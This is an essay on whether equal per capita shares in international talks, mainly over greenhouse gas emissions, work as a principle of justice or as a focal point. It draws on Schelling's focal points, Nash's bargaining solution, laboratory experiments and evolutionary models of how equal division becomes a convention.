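# Equal per capita shares in international talks: focal point or principle of justice?

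## The question and the ideas it needs

The rule of equal per capita shares divides a limited total among countries in proportion to their populations. Governments and scholars have argued for it mostly for greenhouse gas emissions, but it could apply to anything countries agree to limit, including the computing used to train AI models. Its supporters usually present it as a matter of justice. Bargaining theory suggests a more practical reason for its appeal. Negotiators need a division they can all recognise as the obvious one, and an equal division is often the easiest to recognise.

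On 30 October 2002, India's prime minister, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, told a United Nations climate conference in New Delhi that the "ethos of democracy" could support no norm other than "equal per capita rights to global environmental resources". He was responding to suggestions that developing countries should commit to doing more about their emissions, which he said were only a fraction of the world average per person. He added that these countries were poor and emitted no more per unit of output than industrialised countries did. Unlike the claim about rights, reasons like these lose force as a country grows richer. Taken literally, the claim about rights also fixes how much of the atmosphere every country may use.

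India still argues along these lines. At the 2026 conference in Antalya, its environment minister, Bhupender Yadav, called "equitable access" to the remaining carbon budget non-negotiable, according to IANS's *Developed world must discharge climate-finance obligations, says India at COP31* (2026). A carbon budget is the amount of carbon dioxide the world can still emit before it passes a chosen temperature limit. "Equitable" is vaguer than "equal" and doesn't specify a formula for dividing the budget.

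### The formula

Under equal per capita shares,

country's share = total × (country's population ÷ world population).

Suppose the world had only two countries. Country A has 100 million people and emits 60 units a year, and country B has 300 million people and emits 40. Both accept that the total must fall from 100 units to 80. Equal per capita shares would give A 20 units (80 × 100/400) and B 60. So A would have to cut its emissions by two-thirds, while B could raise its own by half.

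Other rules can also be defended as treating the two countries equally. An equal-percentage rule, which cuts each country's present use by the same fraction, would give A 48 units and B 32. Parity, which sets the same absolute limit for each country, would give them 40 each.

Under equal per capita shares, how much a country must cut depends only on the size of the overall cut and on how the country's emissions per head compare with the world average. If the total falls by 20 per cent, a country that emits r times the average per head has to cut by 1 − 0.8/r. In *Resolving Equity Issues in Greenhouse Gas Negotiations* (1991), Michael Toman and Dallas Burtraw of the research institute Resources for the Future estimated that this target would require cuts of more than 70 per cent for the developed world and more than 80 per cent for the United States, which implies that the average American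 then emitted over four times the world average. Rich countries could avoid part of the cut by buying unused rights from poorer ones, but Toman and Burtraw thought rich countries were unlikely to accept the scheme because the payments would be so large.

The formula also leaves open the total to be divided and the year in which to count the population. Toman and Burtraw mentioned provisions to avoid rewarding rapid population growth, and adjustments for the industrial countries' heavier past use of the atmosphere. Each of these changes the shares, and someone who believes in equal rights could favour any of them.

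### Disagreement outcome, range of agreement, focal point

Whether A would sign such an agreement depends on what it could get without one. *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory* (Muthoo, 2000) illustrates this with the sale of a house. Aruna values her house at £50,000 and will sell for that price or more, and Mohan will pay up to £70,000. Each party's disagreement outcome is what it gets if the talks fail. In this example, Aruna keeps her house and Mohan keeps his money. The range of agreement is the set of divisions that every party prefers to its disagreement outcome, which here is any price between £50,000 and £70,000.

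Better alternatives narrow the range of prices that both sides would accept. If Aruna can expect to gain £3,000 from another deal should this one fail, and Mohan £7,000, then only prices between £53,000 and £63,000 are worth agreeing to. The midpoint drops from £60,000 to £58,000. So even "splitting the gains equally" means different things depending on what each side could get without this deal.

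In the two-country example, suppose A would rather let the talks fail than accept fewer than 35 units, and B would rather let them fail than accept fewer than 25. A's share can then lie anywhere from 35 to 55 units. Parity and the equal-percentage rule both give A a share within this range. Equal per capita shares would give A 20 units, well below the range, so A would have no reason to agree without some other benefit.

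Both countries prefer every division inside the range to failure, so each could be talked out of its position, and each knows this about the other. Something has to stop the haggling. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1960) proposed that it often ends at a focal point, an outcome that bargainers converge on because each expects the others to find it conspicuous. In his simplest example, a couple lose each other in a department store and have no plan for meeting. Each heads for the place that seems so obvious that the other must think it obvious too.

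Schelling supported the idea with informal experiments on people who could not communicate, and he thought it carried over to negotiators who could. Well before anyone held a climate conference, he noticed that long talks over complicated formulas often ended in something as crude as equal shares, or shares in proportion to a common magnitude such as national product or population.

### Three explanations of the proposal's support

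Suppose a delegate proposes equal per capita shares and the proposal gains support well beyond her own delegation. Self-interest explains some of this support. Any country that emits less per person than the average gets a larger share under this rule than under equal-percentage cuts, which helps explain India's attachment to the principle. But self-interest does not explain why the proposal appeals to people who would gain nothing from it, or why its opponents so often feel they have to answer it.

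One explanation for support for equal shares is that people are entitled to them and supporters recognise this. An entitlement is a moral claim to a share that holds whether or not anyone agrees to it. It might rest on the idea that nobody made the atmosphere, so nobody has a better claim to it than anyone else. The entitlement alone does not explain anyone's behaviour, because people could have a right to equal shares that everybody ignored. Belief in the entitlement affects the talks, and people could hold that belief even if no such right existed. Whether the belief is true is a question for moral philosophy, and a study of negotiators cannot settle it.

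People may also care enough about fairness to give something up for it. This is a claim about motives, and it can be true of someone who has no view about rights. Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2020), in *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games*, list several motives that economists have used to explain equal splits in the laboratory. Players may dislike inequality itself, want to retaliate against a low offer they see as unkind, feel guilty about letting others down, or feel uncomfortable about breaking a social norm of equal sharing. Like tastes, these motives can be stronger or weaker, and people can weigh them against money.

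The coordination explanation does not require bargainers to hold moral beliefs or care about fairness. A bargainer who wants as much as possible for her own side may still settle for an equal division, because she expects the others to hold out for it and sees no other division they would all accept. Schelling thought that even a 50–50 split is arbitrary, and that it seems fair only when nobody has information, such as who needs the money or who supplied it, that would show it to be unfair.

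These explanations are compatible, and all of them are probably at work to some degree in a real negotiation. An equal division of $100 seems plausible, as Schelling put it, "for too many reasons". He also thought that the reasons strengthen each other, since people converge more easily on a result that everyone knows is fair. A delegate who is indifferent to equality may still propose an equal split because she knows that the public at home and abroad cares about equality. So the frequency of equal splits alone is weak evidence for any one explanation. Isoni and colleagues draw this conclusion about experiments, and it applies at least as strongly to diplomacy, where nobody can rerun the talks with one feature changed.

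### What each explanation predicts

The way to make progress is to look at situations in which the explanations come apart. Four kinds of change are useful.

| Change | Belief in an entitlement | Concern for fairness | Coordination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equality becomes less conspicuous | Support stays where it was | Support hardly moves, provided the shares hardly move | Support falls, even if the shares hardly move |
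| A rival equal division appears | Support stays with the equality that people think they have a right to | Support goes to the division that equalises what people care about | Support splits, or shifts to whichever division is more conspicuous |
| Equality becomes costly | Believers hold to it at a loss | Support declines as the price rises | Support holds until another division stands out more, or until the equal one leaves the range of agreement |
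| One side can do well without a deal | The claim stands even if that side refuses to sign | That side concedes something, up to what fairness is worth to it | Equality has no pull outside the range of agreement |

The predictions in the first row are the clearest, and experimenters have tested them with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide some money, and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If it is rejected, both get nothing. Güth, Huck and Müller (2001), in *The relevance of equal splits in ultimatum games*, replaced the exactly equal option with a nearly equal one that slightly favoured one of the players. Proposers then made fair offers less often. So small a change should barely matter to someone who merely dislikes inequality, so the result seems to support the coordination explanation. However, an attempt to replicate it, *The Relevance of Relative Position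 in Ultimatum Games*, found no support for a focal-point explanation. Instead, it seemed to matter which player started out ahead, as people expected a proposer to be selfish if the generous option would reverse the order.

Shares can be equal in different ways, so we cannot predict anything from a person's belief in an entitlement until they say what it is an entitlement to. It might be equal emissions per person or equal sacrifice. In their article on the climate talks, Toman and Burtraw compared a population-based right to emit with equal-percentage cuts, payment according to income and payment according to emissions, and found some precedent for each. If equal per capita shares appealed only because they were conspicuous, these alternatives should have weakened their appeal, and Toman and Burtraw did conclude that the negotiators had no clear focal point. The alternatives would not have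 swayed someone who firmly believed in equal rights to the atmosphere.

Cost is a good test of whether equality works like a taste. If two people can agree on either $5 each or $8 for one and $6 for the other, the person who would get $6 has to give up a dollar to have equality. She will do so only if being $2 behind bothers her more than losing the dollar. If equality cost her enough, she would accept the unequal agreement. Galeotti et al. (2018) describe the more general problem that bargainers who insist on equality have to accept a smaller total when no agreement offers both equal earnings and the largest total. *Efficiency, Equality, and Labeling* (Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues, 2014) reports experiments with open negotiation and a deadline, in which players tended strongly to agree on divisions that were efficient (neither player could gain without the other losing) and as equal as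 efficiency allowed. This finding counts against the view that the players saw an equal share as a right. It helps less in choosing between the other two explanations, because an efficient division can be conspicuous too.

Fairness and coordination may not be enough to secure a deal when one side can do well without one. Nations are unlikely to accept an agreement that costs them more than adapting alone, by building sea walls or changing their farming. Toman and Burtraw treated such options as constraints on any treaty.

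Proposers in a laboratory experiment offered near-even splits more often when it was harder to work out who was in a weak position. Agranov, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining*, had groups of three divide a prize by majority vote, so a proposer needed only one partner. In the simplest version, with one round, everyone could see what each player would receive if the vote failed. Proposers at the California Institute of Technology mostly sought a single partner, always the one with the weaker fallback, and kept 77 per cent of the prize on average in those offers. Only 9 per cent of those offers were close to an even split between the two partners. With three rounds, players had to reason backwards through later votes to work out who was weak. In the three-round games where one partner was weak in theory, 62 per cent of the two-person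 offers to that partner were close to even.

A fixed taste for fairness cannot produce that change, since nothing about the prize or the players made equality more deserved than before. But the result does not simply favour coordination either. The players who voted on the offers gave weight to fairness in the complicated games but showed no sign of doing so in the simple ones, and proposers were partly responding to that. Concern for fairness may itself depend on how well people can judge their own strength. Equality in a two-person offer also left the third player with almost nothing, which is not what advocates of equal shares for everyone mean by equality.

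Whether equal per capita shares are a focal point or a principle of justice affects what a delegate can do with the proposal. A focal point lasts only as long as the parties expect one another to see it, and Schelling pointed out that a negotiator who dislikes the obvious outcome can try to obscure it by finding several definitions for every term and adding "noise". If obviousness is all that supports equal per capita shares, a delegate has no grounds for complaint when equal-percentage cuts become more obvious, and no claim left once the conference has failed. But if people have a right to equal shares, a country that uses more than its share wrongs the others with or without a treaty, and their delegates can make the same claim at the next conference.

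## How a conspicuous division settles a bargain

Schelling asked 40 people to divide $100 with a partner they could not talk to. Each wrote down a claim. If the two claims totaled $100 or less, both players would get what they had claimed. Otherwise, neither would get anything. Thirty-six of the 40 claimed $50.

The problem is an example of the demand game, which the mathematician John Nash introduced in 1953. Suppose Ann expects Ben to claim $30. Her best claim is $70, since a lower claim would leave money unclaimed and a higher one would get her nothing. If Ben expects Ann to claim $70, his best claim is $30. So 70/30 is an equilibrium, meaning that neither player can do better by changing only their own claim. The same is true of 50/50, 80/20 and every other division that adds up to $100, so two rational and selfish players who understand this still don't know what to claim.

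Players who can't settle on one division may do badly. Rasmusen (2020), in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, mentions another equilibrium in which both players choose at random between claiming $30 and claiming $70. The equilibrium requires each to claim $70 four times in seven. About a third of the time, both claim $70 and get nothing. Each player makes $30 on average, compared with $50 from an even split.

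Real bargainers talk and revise their offers many times. Crawford (2013), in *Behavioural Economics*, argues that the demand game can still represent what they do if delay before some deadline does them little harm. Then the only part of a bargainer's strategy that matters is the lowest share she can be brought to accept by the deadline, and the two lowest shares work like the two written claims. On this view, bargaining is essentially a coordination problem. People who know everything about each other's interests can still fail to agree, because each has to guess the lowest share the other will accept.

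### What each side can get without a deal

Now suppose Ann gets $30 if the talks fail, while Ben still gets nothing. She will refuse any share below $30, so the range of agreement runs from 30/70 to 100/0. Every exact division in that range is still an equilibrium.

In 1950 Nash had proposed a way to pick one. His solution is the division that maximises the product of the two players' gains over their disagreement outcomes. If money is worth the same to Ann and Ben and her share is x, the product is

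(x − 30) × (100 − x),

which is largest when x = 65. Ann then gets $65 and Ben $35, and each is $35 better off than without a deal. Nash derived the rule from conditions that he thought a reasonable solution should meet. Two of them do most of the work here: the players should waste nothing, and swapping their names should make no difference.

An even split gives a smaller product of gains (20 × 50 = 1,000, against 35 × 35 = 1,225), but it is still in the range of agreement. If Ann and Ben both expect 50/50, each would lose by claiming more. Ann's better fallback gives her an argument for $65, but it doesn't make accepting $50 irrational.

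The case changes if her disagreement outcome rises to $60.

| Ann gets without a deal | Ann's share can lie between | Nash's solution | Is 50/50 in the range of agreement? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $0 | $0 and $100 | 50/50 | Yes |
| $30 | $30 and $100 | 65/35 | Yes |
| $60 | $60 and $100 | 80/20 | No |

If Ann gets $60 without a deal, she would lose $10 by accepting an even split. Ben knows this, so he cannot expect her to accept, and she cannot expect him to expect it. An even split therefore cannot be a focal point, however conspicuous it is. Equal per capita shares had the same problem in the two-country example, where they gave country A fewer units than it would accept. They could become a focal point there only with some addition, such as a payment to A or a change that made failure to agree worse for A.

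Schelling thought players might use Nash's condition about swapping names as a clue, but he denied that rationality required it. He imagined two people in identical positions who quickly agree to divide $100 into $80 and $20, and asked what mistake the one with $20 had made. She expected her partner to insist on $80, and he did. Both had only true beliefs, and neither could have gained by holding out. We may wonder how they came to expect 80/20, but they made no error in expecting it. If they count in cents, they can divide the money in 9,999 ways that give both something, so they need a way to single one out. Symmetry works well for this if nothing else about the situation stands out. Two mathematicians might even converge on Nash's solution if each knew the other was a mathematician.

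### Schelling's puzzles

Schelling called his respondents an "unscientific sample", and some of the groups were tiny. The puzzles are still worth examining because several have the same structure as the $100 problem but quite different answers.

One experiment tests whether people will follow a clue that works against them. Two players choose heads or tails without communicating, and they earn money only if their choices match. Matching on heads pays $3 to A and $2 to B, while matching on tails reverses the two amounts. Sixteen of 22 people in A's position chose heads, and so did 15 of 22 in B's. Most of the Bs gave up their chance at the larger prize, apparently because heads customarily comes before tails and they expected the As to rely on that.

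In another puzzle, two people with incomes of $100 and $150 must pay $25 in tax between them. Each writes down how much he will pay. If the two amounts total at least $25, each pays what he wrote; otherwise, each pays the full $25. Five of the six people given the higher income wrote $15, and seven of the ten given the lower income wrote $10, which in both cases is a tenth of the person's income.

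The tax problem has the same structure as the $100 problem. It is as if each person had already paid $25 and the two could share a $25 refund if their claims were compatible. The incomes don't affect the rules or the prizes, but once people had seen them, an even split no longer seemed the obvious answer. A progressive tax would also have taken account of income, and many people think it fairer, but countless progressive schedules would raise $25, while only one flat rate would.

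These answers alone don't show whether people were looking for an obvious division or a fair one, since a flat tax could be both. In a variant of the problem, Schelling added details such as family size and spending habits, and most people in both positions went back to splitting the tax equally. This favours the coordination explanation. People looking for a fair tax should have welcomed the extra facts, because a large family is a reason to pay less, whereas people trying to match a stranger's answer would see that there were now many ways to combine the facts and fall back on the simplest rule. However, Schelling gave no figures for the variant, and some people may just have found the fair answer too hard to work out.

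People also followed an outsider's suggestion. In a puzzle about lost property, the owner of $16 offers the finder $2, the finder demands half, and they must then write down their claims without further discussion. Before they do, a respected mediator proposes $11 for the owner and $5 for the finder. All eight owners and all seven finders claimed those amounts. The mediator had no power over them, and other divisions would also have been reasonable, but he had told both that he was making them the same proposal, and it was the last proposal they heard.

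These results offer some encouragement to a delegate who wants equal per capita shares, because people accepted conspicuous divisions that cost them something. But two income figures, or one proposal from a stranger, were enough to move people away from an even split of $100.

### From guessing to negotiating

Schelling gave two arguments that puzzles about partners who can't communicate also apply to diplomats, even though diplomats can talk to one another.

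One argument is that a conspicuous division gives concessions a believable stopping point. Each side knows that the other would rather give way than lose the deal, so a negotiator who concedes has to show that she will not concede again. If she has been demanding 60 per cent and drops to 50, she can plausibly stop there, because 50 is a focal point and she can defend it with Schelling's question, "If not here, where?" If she drops to 49, her opponent will wonder why she should not go on to 48. Schelling compared her to an army that retreats to a river. Everyone can see why the army would make a stand at the river, whereas stopping somewhere in the fields behind it would look like a pause.

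A small concession can therefore be harder to make than a large one. A negotiator who has held out for half is unlikely to settle for 47 per cent, because giving up the principle for three points suggests that she will give up more. He likewise thought that, among people who try to stop smoking, more quit altogether than manage to stay at a few cigarettes a day.

The other argument, which Schelling put in an appendix, is about deadlines. Suppose that two people have until midnight to divide some money and can talk as much as they like. Each keeps a current offer on record, and at midnight a referee checks whether the two offers fit. Changing an offer takes a little time, so there is a last moment at which either player can start to change one. At that moment, each acts without knowing what the other is doing, and neither has time to respond. The last stage of the negotiation is therefore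 a silent demand game. If both players can foresee how that game would end, neither has to accept a worse result beforehand, because each can refuse to agree until then.

The deadline argument assumes that both sides are equally able to change their offers until the end, and he doubted that this was typical. His counterexample is a room with a turnstile that lets people out but not back in. A player who records an offer that favours her and then leaves can no longer change it, so the other must accept it or get nothing, even if everyone had expected an even split. Governments can do something similar by limiting their own options before a conference, for instance through a law that forbids their delegates to go beyond a certain figure. A conference that fails can also usually meet again, so its last night is seldom a final deadline of the kind his argument assumes.

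The point about stopping places applies even without a deadline, and I find it the more convincing guide to diplomacy. But Schelling claimed only that coordination was one of the important principles in open negotiation, and that the focal points might change once people could speak. Later experiments with open bargaining support his caution. Isoni and colleagues conclude from them that arbitrary cues may have only a secondary effect.

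### Round numbers and terms of reference

Schelling's evidence about real negotiations was mostly anecdotal. He remarked that long talks tend to end in equal shares, in shares proportionate to population or some other common magnitude, or in the shares that the parties had agreed in an earlier negotiation, even one with no logical bearing on the present case. He pointed to the oil royalties that Middle Eastern governments negotiated after the Second World War, many of which settled at 50–50 within a few years. He thought that once there was a conspicuous precedent, people had little will to bargain over anything else.

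His example of a common magnitude was the United Nations Relief and Rehabilitation Administration (UNRRA), which 44 governments founded in November 1943 to help countries recovering from occupation. The governments had many possible formulas for sharing the cost, and they chose a flat 1 per cent of gross national product. He could think of no simpler formula or rounder number.

The details differ a little from his account. Woodward's *UNRRA* puts the recommended contribution at about 1 per cent of national income for the year to June 1943, and says it applied only to members that the enemy had not invaded. The founding session opened in Atlantic City on 10 November. The Greymouth Evening Star's *Relief Assessment* (1943) reports that the delegates had unanimously agreed on the formula by 21 November, and puts the American share at roughly $1.5 billion. The delegates therefore settled the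 largest bill in less than two weeks, although governments had been preparing the organisation for months.

It is hard to say how much of this was due to the formula's simplicity. The United States preferred it and was going to pay more than half the money, which would have given almost any American proposal a good chance. Schelling conceded this but thought it helped his example as much as it hurt it, presumably because even the strongest party found it worthwhile to ask for something simple. After a New Zealand delegate objected that a flat rate was harder on poor countries, the plan became less simple, allowing governments that could not afford 1 per cent to give what they could. Diplomats can evidently agree on an uneven list of numbers too, since the same conference used a separate schedule of percentages for UNRRA's much smaller administrative budget, from 40 per cent for the United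 States down to a twentieth of 1 per cent for the poorest members.

A fixed contribution per inhabitant would have been as simple as a fixed percentage of income. Few delegates are likely to have thought of it, because they were raising money and had figures for national income in front of them. Schelling had this kind of influence in mind when he said that much of a negotiator's skill goes into setting the stage. By the time a committee starts arguing about costs, its terms of reference may already call them "dues" or "taxes". Members of a club often pay equal dues, while taxes bring incomes to mind. The statistics the committee's staff have prepared, the earlier negotiations its members took part in, and the other issues on the agenda also matter.

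If the background papers for talks on an emissions limit list each country's emissions per head, equal per capita shares are the obvious way to remove the differences. If they list percentage changes since a base year, an equal percentage cut looks more natural. Neither table contains an argument about what anyone is owed. But whoever chooses the table may affect the result more than the delegates who later argue for or against it, and a focal point arranged this way will favour some countries over others. Thomas Schelling thought that an obvious outcome could be a source of bargaining power, and did not merely reflect the power each side already had.

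### What fairness adds

Schelling thought that the even split attracts people by its mathematical simplicity, whether or not it is fair. He illustrated this with a quarrel over a ransom. If a kidnapper demands $100 and the family offers nothing, $50 is exactly halfway, as it is in the game with two strangers, but nobody would call it a fair price. Still, Schelling didn't think that fairness was an illusion or that bargainers ignored it.

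When an outcome seems fair to everyone, people may settle on it because they want to do the right thing, or because it is the only outcome they can all focus on. Thomas Schelling suspected that observers overrate the first reason. For example, when public opinion seems to force negotiators into a reasonable compromise, part of its influence may come from showing each side what the other expects.

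This is plausible but hard to measure, because a government that gives way to public opinion may be afraid of its voters, may agree with them, or may see that the other government has heard those voters too. To get around this, he suggested imagining that the negotiators had to reach agreement without speaking. If a prominent moral standard would guide them then, it can coordinate their expectations. This shows that fairness could work this way, but not how much of its effect in an actual negotiation comes from coordination.

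Schelling went further and suggested that the public's moral opinions often reflect the need for a simple rationale that people can share. If he was right, many people who support equal per capita shares as a matter of justice do so because equality was the easiest standard for a large public to agree on. He offered no evidence for this, and his puzzles can't provide any, because the people solving them already have their opinions.

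### Why "no gas" was easier than "some gas"

Germany and the Western Allies did not use poison gas against each other on the battlefield in the Second World War, though Japan did use it in China. Schelling regarded the restraint as a largely tacit agreement, although it had antecedents. He asked whether the two sides could have settled on another limit, such as using gas only against soldiers, only in defence, or only after a warning. Some of these rules might have been more even-handed in their effect on the war. But unlike "no gas", each would have raised questions about how much gas, where and in what circumstances, and enemies who could hardly communicate had no way to answer them. A failed first attempt at a limit might also have ruined the chances of any limit at all.

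Fear of retaliation alone could explain much of the restraint, but it doesn't explain as well why the limit was zero, since each side could also have threatened to retaliate against any use beyond some small amount. He saw a similar case in the Korean War, where the line between atomic weapons and all others held. He thought a limit on the size of atomic weapons would have been much harder to sustain.

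"No gas" is a uniform ceiling, which applies to everyone alike and allocates no shares. Its advantage over any rule for dividing a positive amount is that negotiators don't have to choose between equal per capita shares, the equal-percentage rule and parity, since all three give every country zero when the total is zero. The principle of equal per capita shares is simple, but each country's share depends on the total and on a population count. Negotiators can dispute both without appearing to give up the principle, so it may protect them less well against small concessions than a flat prohibition would.

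### Two objections

Equal splits might have an explanation other than conspicuousness. Economists have built models in which selfish players reach an equal or nearly equal split by calculation alone. In Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model, two players take turns making offers, and the money loses value with each round of delay. If a dollar in the next round is worth δ dollars now to both players, the player who makes the first offer gets 1/(1 + δ) of the total, which is 50.25 per cent when δ is 0.99.

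Rasmusen offers a simpler model. Each player chooses how tough to be. Toughness wins a larger share if the talks succeed but makes them more likely to fail. In his basic example, if Ann's toughness is x and Ben's is y, the talks fail with probability (x + y)/12, and otherwise Ann gets x/(x + y) of the prize. Her expected share is therefore

x/(x + y) − x/12.

If Ben chooses 3, Ann does best by choosing 3 as well, and vice versa. They divide the prize equally whenever they agree, which in this example is only half the time. Other versions keep the even split and make failure as rare as one likes. The split is even because a player with the larger share has more to lose if the talks fail, and so has less reason to be tough.

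These models weaken the inference from equal splits to focal points. But they don't easily explain the tax problem, in which people changed their answers after seeing two numbers that made no difference to the game. In Rasmusen's model, a player who is more afraid of risk gets a smaller share. If anything, then, a poorer person who worried more about losing $25 should have paid more of the tax, but most people had him pay less.

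The models explain equal per capita shares even less well. In them, the two bargainers split the gains equally because they are equally patient or equally afraid of failure, whatever their populations. Two equally patient governments would divide the gains from a treaty in half even if one represented a hundred times as many people. This kind of calculation therefore can't explain why negotiators are drawn towards equal shares per person.

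The more damaging objection is that theorists can always find a focal point afterwards. Almost any outcome is the roundest, oldest, most central or most equal in some respect, so a theorist who already knows the result can say that it was conspicuous. Schelling himself did this with a puzzle in which people saw the results of a first ballot and then had to vote for whichever candidate they expected the others to choose. When Robinson led Jones by 29 votes to 28, 20 out of 22 people chose Robinson. Schelling then tied the two at 28, intending to show how hard it is to coordinate without a clue, but 16 out of 18 people chose Jones. He had not predicted this, and concluded afterwards that Jones had won because his name came earlier on the list, which may well be true.

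His best reply is that conspicuousness can be measured separately. We can ask some people which division they would choose if they could not talk to each other, then use their answers to predict what other people will agree on when they can talk. He also imagined wiring two bargainers to something like a lie detector, to see whether their reactions converged on the same outcome as a pointer moved across the possibilities. Nobody had run that experiment when he wrote, but the first method, which is simpler, makes the theory testable, at least in a laboratory.

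The objection stands for historical cases. Nobody asked the delegates at Atlantic City beforehand which formula they expected the others to expect, so the main evidence that 1 per cent was conspicuous is that they adopted it. Anyone who calls equal per capita shares a focal point in climate talks faces the same difficulty. Frequent proposals for equal shares show that the idea occurs to people, but a focal point also requires each government to expect the others to settle on them.

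Schelling accepted that no one could predict by logic alone which clue people would pick. Their choice depends on the time, the place and what they know about one another, and he thought this part of game theory would always need evidence. He also left open where the clues come from. People choose heads over tails because they are used to saying it first, and they may divide $100 evenly because they have seen others do so all their lives. Isoni and colleagues note that it is still unclear whether people adopt conventions because they are conspicuous or find them conspicuous because they are already conventions.

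## How equal division can become a custom without a principle

A convention is a stable pattern of behaviour that each person follows because others do, even though a different pattern could have worked. Drivers in Britain keep to the left without believing that the left is morally better. Since the 1990s, economists and philosophers have built models in which equal division spreads in a similar way. The people in these models want only to get more for themselves. They remember how earlier bargains went, or copy whoever is doing well, and often nearly all of them end up asking for half. If something like this happened in real societies, it would help explain why an even split now seems obvious to people.

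### Demands of 3, 5 and 7

In *Why Natural Social Contracts are Not Fair*, O'Connor (2022) uses a small version of the demand game. Two people divide 10 units, and each can demand 3, 5 or 7. As before, both get nothing if their demands total more than 10.

| Demand | Payoff against 3 | Payoff against 5 | Payoff against 7 | Average payoff if 3/7 of people demand 3 and 4/7 demand 7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
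| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 2.1 |
| 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

If everyone demands 5, anyone who switches to 7 gets nothing and anyone who switches to 3 loses 2 units. The custom therefore holds even if nobody approves of it.

The mixture in the last column is also stable. People who demand 7 get it only when they meet someone who demands 3, which happens three times in seven, so they average 3 units. People who demand 3 always get it. A newcomer who demands 5 would also succeed three times in seven, averaging about 2.1 units, and would do better to copy either group. On average, the population wastes 40 per cent of what it could have shared, because in about a third of meetings both people demand 7 and get nothing, and in others both demand 3 and leave 4 units unclaimed.

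In *Evolution of the Social Contract* (1996), the philosopher Brian Skyrms studied which of these states a population would reach. He assumed that demands that earn more than average become more common and those that earn less become rarer, as would happen if people copied whoever was successful. The result depends on the starting mix. If a third of the population makes each demand, demanding 5 earns 3.3 units, compared with 3 for the low demand and 2.3 for the high one, so the demand for 5 spreads. If 40 per cent demand 3, 10 per cent demand 5 and 50 per cent demand 7, demanding 5 earns only 2.5 and dies out.

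In Skyrms's simulations, more starting points led to equal division than to unequal mixtures of demands. Demanding half has an advantage because it is the only demand that uses up the whole resource when two people who make it meet. But Skyrms conceded that the model was not an impressive explanation of egalitarian customs, because too many starting points still led to inequality.

His remedy was to let people meet others like themselves more often than they would by chance, as they might if they dealt mostly with neighbours they had learned from. A small tendency to do so was enough to make equal division win from every starting point he considered. In the 3-5-7 example, if some fraction of each person's meetings are with people who make the same demand and the rest are random, a newcomer who demands 5 does better than the people in the unequal mixture when that fraction is above 6/35, or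 slightly more than one meeting in six. Critics questioned whether people do meet their own kind more often. The assumption seems reasonable for villagers, but less so for governments at a world conference, which have to deal with everyone.

### Learning from precedent

In 1993 the economist H. Peyton Young published a different model, in which people respond to precedent. *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model* (Axtell, Epstein and Young, 2000) simplified it to demands of 30, 50 or 70 per cent, the same game as the one above. In each period, pairs of people meet at random. Each person remembers what her last few opponents demanded and expects the next one to behave like them. She usually makes the demand that would earn her the most on average, but occasionally chooses at random.

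For example, suppose four of a woman's last ten opponents demanded 3, three demanded 5 and three demanded 7. She can expect 3 units from demanding 3, 3.5 from demanding 5 and 2.8 from demanding 7. So she demands 5, and her opponent now remembers one more 5, which makes him a little more likely to demand 5 next time. Once everyone remembers nothing but 5s, only the random choices can disturb the custom.

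These random choices also favour equality in the long run. Someone used to equal division won't demand 3 until more than two-fifths of the opponents she remembers have demanded 7. Someone used to the unequal mixture might start demanding 5 when only slightly more than a sixth of the opponents she remembers have demanded 5. It therefore usually takes more mistakes to destroy the equal custom than to create it. If people have long memories, the population is large enough and mistakes are rare, the population will eventually spend most of its time at or near equal division.

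A group can take a very long time to reach equal division. Axtell and colleagues simulated ten people who started in the unequal mixture and chose at random a tenth of the time. When each person remembered 13 opponents, the group took more than 100,000 periods on average to get there. When each remembered 18, it took about a million. The UN climate conference has met only about once a year since 1995, so a long-run result is little help in predicting where the negotiators will end up. What happened in the first few rounds matters more, because everyone remembers it.

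Young's model assumes that people expect the future to repeat the past, which may be unrealistic. *Clever Agents in Young's Evolutionary Bargaining Model* (Sáez-Martí and Weibull, 1999) added players who anticipate this and respond to what an ordinary player is about to do. These players sometimes gained from doing so, but as long as everyone was equally well informed about past bargains, the long-run outcome was still Nash's solution, as in Young's model. When the two sides are alike, that solution is an even split.

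### When people can tell groups apart

Everyone in these examples looks the same. If some people were visibly green and others yellow, they could also follow a rule under which greens demand 7 from yellows and yellows demand 3 from greens. This rule divides the whole amount, and a yellow who demands 5 from a green gets nothing. It is as stable as equal division, though the colours have no bearing on what anyone needs or deserves.

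Axtell and colleagues simulated 50 "dark" and 50 "light" people, who were identical except for the label and remembered how each kind of opponent had behaved. Some runs led to equal division everywhere. In another, after 225 periods, people split evenly with their own kind, but the dark group took 70 per cent whenever the two kinds met. In a third, the dark group split evenly among themselves and dominated the light group, whose members kept failing to agree with one another. The dark group owed its advantage to a few early accidents. Equal division was still the most stable state in the very long run, but the groups left the unequal states so rarely, even with only ten people of each kind, that the modellers did not try to measure how long it took.

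O'Connor concludes that we should not expect customs of division to be fair in societies with visible groups, and almost all societies have such groups. This applies even more strongly to countries, because delegates know which country each of them represents, which countries are rich and which emit the most. A custom that lets large emitters keep larger shares, as the equal-percentage rule does, could last in the same way as a custom of equal shares. Learning from precedent therefore explains how equal division could become customary, but gives little reason to expect it in international talks.

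### Conventions in the laboratory

Van Huyck, Battalio and colleagues (1995), in *On the Origin of Convention*, observed conventions forming among 172 students in 14 sessions. The students played dozens of rounds, each with an anonymous partner drawn at random. In the simplest version, both players chose among three ways of dividing a dollar (60–40, 50–50 and 40–60) and were paid only if they chose the same one. In the first five rounds of the two sessions that used this version, students chose the even split 79 per cent of the time. In the last five rounds, all 70 pairs divided the dollar equally. Since most students chose the even split from the start, they probably already had this custom before the experiment.

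The only change in the other 12 sessions was that a player who tried for 60 cents got 30 cents even if the two choices did not match. An even split still gave both players 50 cents, and no other division was both equal and efficient. Yet in 11 of the 12 sessions nobody was choosing it by the end, because trying for 60 had become safe while trying for 50 was still a gamble. Choosing 50 was worthwhile only if more than 60 per cent of possible partners would do the same, and in the first five rounds of these sessions the proportion choosing 50 never rose above 40 per cent.

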